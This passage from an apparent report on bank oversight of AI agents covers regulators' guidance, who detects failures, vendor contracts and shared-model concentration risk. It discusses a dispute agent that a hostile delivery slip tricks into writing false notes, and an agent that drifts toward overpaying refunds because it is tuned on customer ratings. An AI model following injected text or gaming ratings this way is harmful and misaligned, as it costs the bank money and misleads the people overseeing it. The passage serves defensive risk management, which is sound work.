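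The OCC's approach is closest to a third arrangement, in which existing departments share the work. The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because AI can introduce or amplify risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. A bank needn't set a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to accept) for AI. On this view, privacy staff would handle a leak of card transactions and compliance staff would handle a misleading letter, while a new AI department would have to learn what both already know. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may still name an accountable executive and an owner for each use.

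### Who would catch what

The dispute agent's two main failures test these arrangements differently. The ratings below are judgements based on what each department normally looks for.

| Arrangement | Hostile delivery slip | Drift towards refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Extended model risk management | Finds the open path from slips to notes, but may miss new attacks unless it hires testers | Best chance, because comparing decisions over time is its ordinary work |
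| Separate AI function | Good chance if it employs people who write attacks | Good chance if the disputes department shares its data |
| Existing departments | Good chance if someone tells security that the agent reads slips | Probably missed |

Security staff would have to find the weakness by testing the agent before launch. If they missed it, the fraud team might later notice that one merchant kept winning.

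Every existing department could miss the drift. Security staff would find no attacker. Compliance staff look mainly for customers the bank has treated badly, and these customers are getting money. Each credit is within its limit, so it would not stand out in a report on operational losses. The vendor has changed nothing, and the head of disputes sees customer ratings go up. In the earlier example with *g* = 0.9, the excess after eight rounds of tuning is 11.4 percentage points, or about $205,000 a month.

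If the work is shared, the bank therefore also needs someone outside the disputes department to look for failures that nobody is responsible for. In a large bank, that person would naturally belong in the model-risk department, and security staff would run the attack tests. A separate AI function could do the same job, but it would first need the independence and authority that model validators already have. A small bank could assign the job to one executive and hire an outside tester. The Federal Reserve and the OCC accept outside help with model risk if the bank oversees the work and makes it part of its own risk management.

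### The objection that validation is too slow

Lenders have long complained that model risk management delays new technology. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) argued in a letter to the White House's science office that clarifying the guidance, then nearly 15 years old, would reduce barriers to AI adoption.

The usual reply is that a bank can match validation effort to risk. For example, if a bank has 200 uses of AI and a full validation takes one person six weeks, validating everything fully would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 people working a 46-week year. If the bank instead gives 10 uses the full six weeks, 40 uses two weeks each and the other 150 half a day each, the total falls to 155 person-weeks, or between three and four people for the year.

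This addresses the complaint about cost better than the one about delay, because the most valuable agents are often among the ten that still wait six weeks. The bank can shorten that wait by launching in stages. Validators would first have to test a version of the dispute agent that only drafts decisions, using hostile slips. Clerks could then use that version while validators test the one that issues credits itself.

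Ranking doesn't help with an attack already under way either. How fast the bank responds then depends on who may suspend the agent.

### What banks have done so far

McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that most of the European banks it surveyed had not decided how to validate these systems.

| Step for generative AI | Done | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model governance | 29% | 36% |
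| Updated the definition of a model | 32% | 32% |
| Dedicated validation team, also for agents | 25% | 14% |
| Specific validation standards | 18% | 32% |
| Dedicated validation tools | 4% | 43% |

The survey's sample was probably small. Every percentage in the table fits a sample of 28 banks, where 4% is one bank and 25% is seven, although 56 would fit equally well. With 28 banks, the 95% confidence interval for the validation team figure would be roughly 13% to 43%, even if they were chosen at random. The survey is therefore good evidence that specialised tools are rare, but weak evidence about whether validation teams are more common than standards.

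McKinsey also asked who develops generative and agentic AI. A central team did all of it at 25% of the banks, separate business areas did it at 32%, and 43% used a mixture. In the last two groups, a model-risk department can't find every agent by asking one team. The number of validations had also risen by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation the following year.

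These answers describe how banks organise the work, and none of them shows which arrangement catches more failures.

### When a vendor controls the model

So far the bank has built its own platform and bought only the language model. If it instead bought the whole dispute agent from a platform vendor whose product runs on another company's model, the disputes department would depend on a model developer with which the bank has no contract. Greenberg Traurig calls this a fourth-party arrangement and reports that, under the OCC's framework, outsourcing does not generally shift accountability away from the bank.

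Banks have bought scorecards from vendors for decades, often without seeing the code or the data behind them. The Federal Reserve and OCC still expect a bank to validate such a model by learning about its design and comparing its results with outcomes. This validation works less well for a hosted agent because the vendor can change it at any time. Steptoe's list of risks in the OCC's framework includes systems whose capabilities change without adequate visibility.

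It seems sensible to give each duty to the company that controls the relevant part of the system.

| Subject | Model developer | Platform vendor | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Trains the model to resist it and publishes attack tests | Prevents documents from triggering forbidden actions | Tests the complete agent on its own disputes |
| Permissions | Has no access to the bank's accounts | Builds limits that work even if the model is fooled | Sets the limits, such as $500 per credit |
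| Memory and ratings | Does not train on the bank's data without consent | Labels notes by source and can restore old versions | Decides what the agent may save and learn from |
| Changes | Announces new versions and retirement dates | Passes on the notice and reports its own changes | Retests, then accepts or refuses the change |
| Incidents | Reports flaws that affect users | Suspends the agent and hands over its logs | Repays and informs customers |

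Banks need the platform vendor's cooperation most, because the vendor holds the logs and the memory. A bank that received only final decisions could not have traced the false notes back to the slip of 2 March.

### What a contract can secure

Contracts can cover much of this table. A second article in National Law Review suggests adding an AI addendum that covers approved uses, model training, downstream AI providers, material changes, incident reports, audit rights and liability. According to National Law Review, the OCC encourages banks to consider whether they can see what a provider's agents are doing and whether they have the right to test, restrict or terminate them.

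Some contract clauses protect the bank less than they appear to. Suppose the vendor promises 30 days' notice of a new language model and withdraws the old one on the last day. If the bank's full validation takes six weeks, it has to spend nearly two weeks either running an agent it hasn't finished validating or sending the disputes back to clerks. The right to keep using the old version for 90 days would help more. The vendor can promise that only if the model developer has made the same promise to the vendor.

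Liability clauses have a similar gap. If the bank pays $200,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the bank could recover at most a tenth of the $2.0 million that a copied attack cost in the earlier example. The customers whose valid claims the agent refused would still expect the bank to repay them.

No contract can make a language model immune to injection. A vendor can honestly promise to run certain tests and report the results, but a promise that no attack will succeed only determines who pays for the damage when one does. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, adds that a contract may protect a bank's data without specifying how staff may use the output.

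A bank with the right to leave a provider also needs another way to do the work. For the dispute agent, this could mean trained clerks, a copy of the case notes in a form that another platform can read, and a second language model the bank has already tested. Most small banks could probably afford only the first two.

### What other vendors could adopt

Few rules require a company that sells AI customer-service agents to shops or airlines to manage risk as banks do, but those shops and airlines face the same attacks as banks. The American Bankers Association has asked policymakers to encourage voluntary standards and certification in the AI supply chain, according to ABA Banking Journal.

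The cheapest useful step for such a vendor is to send customers a dated record of every change to the model, instructions, filters and tools before the change takes effect. The next is to provide a test copy of the agent that customers can attack without touching real accounts. A vendor could also publish its own attack results, stating who wrote the attack texts and how many different ones were tried, so that buyers could tell 3,000 different attacks from 100 attacks repeated 30 times each.

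Managing feedback loops requires restraint from vendors more than new software. A vendor that tunes one shared model on ratings from all its customers puts them all in a single loop, so a shop with strict refund rules could receive an agent that learned from other customers' ratings to give refunds generously. The vendor can prevent this by keeping each customer's ratings separate unless that customer agrees to share them.

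A company of 20 people could provide effective challenge without a risk department by having an engineer from another product attack each major release, provided the founders let her delay it. Certification would make it easier for buyers to trust a vendor's promise to do this, but it could cover only the platform as sold. If a customer raises the credit limit to $10,000, the certifier hasn't tested the agent with that limit.

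### When many banks use one model

Even a careful bank shares its language model with others. Sharma says that dependence on a few AI providers can create correlated risks across institutions and weaken each firm's own controls. He gives no figures, but the arithmetic shows why correlation matters. If *N* banks have losses of equal variability, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, then

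variability of the average loss = variability of one bank's loss × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

| Number of banks | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 44% | 74% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 71% |
| No limit | 0% | 32% | 71% |

When banks' losses are unrelated, bad luck at one bank mostly cancels out against good luck at another. If the losses have a correlation of only 0.1, about a third of the variability remains no matter how many banks there are. Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger result for the worst outcomes, showing that when agents share a model, adding more agents cannot reduce the risk below a minimum level.

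Nagaraj and Lee also consider how a shared model changes attackers' incentives. Suppose finding a text that works costs $200,000, and the attacker can take $50,000 from each bank before it reacts. Attacking one bank loses money, but if 20 banks use the same model and the text works on all of them, the attacker takes $1 million for the same $200,000. Their result requires the attacker's gain to grow with the number of users while the cost stays fixed. That is plausible, since some attacks in the Gray Swan contest worked on many models.

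The same evidence suggests that using models from different suppliers across banks would stop only some of the attacks. A bank that chose a weaker model for variety could end up easier to attack and still share many of the other banks' weaknesses.

Diversity should help more with accidents, such as a faulty update that reaches every user of one model on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee find that separating agents can keep a failure from spreading but doesn't address a fault they all already have. They also argue that banks will spend too little on prevention, because each bank pays the full cost of its own efforts while others get some of the benefit.

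These results are theoretical, like the rest of the paper, and some of the firmest depend heavily on its assumptions. For example, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no amount of monitoring changes the chance of an irreversible system-wide disaster because they assume, as in their single-agent result, that controls on a running agent cannot stop irreversible actions. Their policy advice to limit shared dependence on any one model before something goes wrong is a reasonable precaution, but they have not shown how much dependence is too much.

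Model risk management already covers this problem within one bank. The Federal Reserve and OCC describe assessing aggregate risk from common data, assumptions and methods as sound practice, and a shared language model is a similar dependence. The OCC's framework for agents mentions concentration but does not imply that a bank must add up its AI risk. A bank can still do so by grouping its inventory by language model and checking which services would stop if one model failed or was compromised by a new attack. It cannot do the same for its competitors. Kurshan and colleagues would give that task to programs run by regulators, using anonymised data from each firm, but supervisors could start by asking every bank which model each of its high-risk agents uses.
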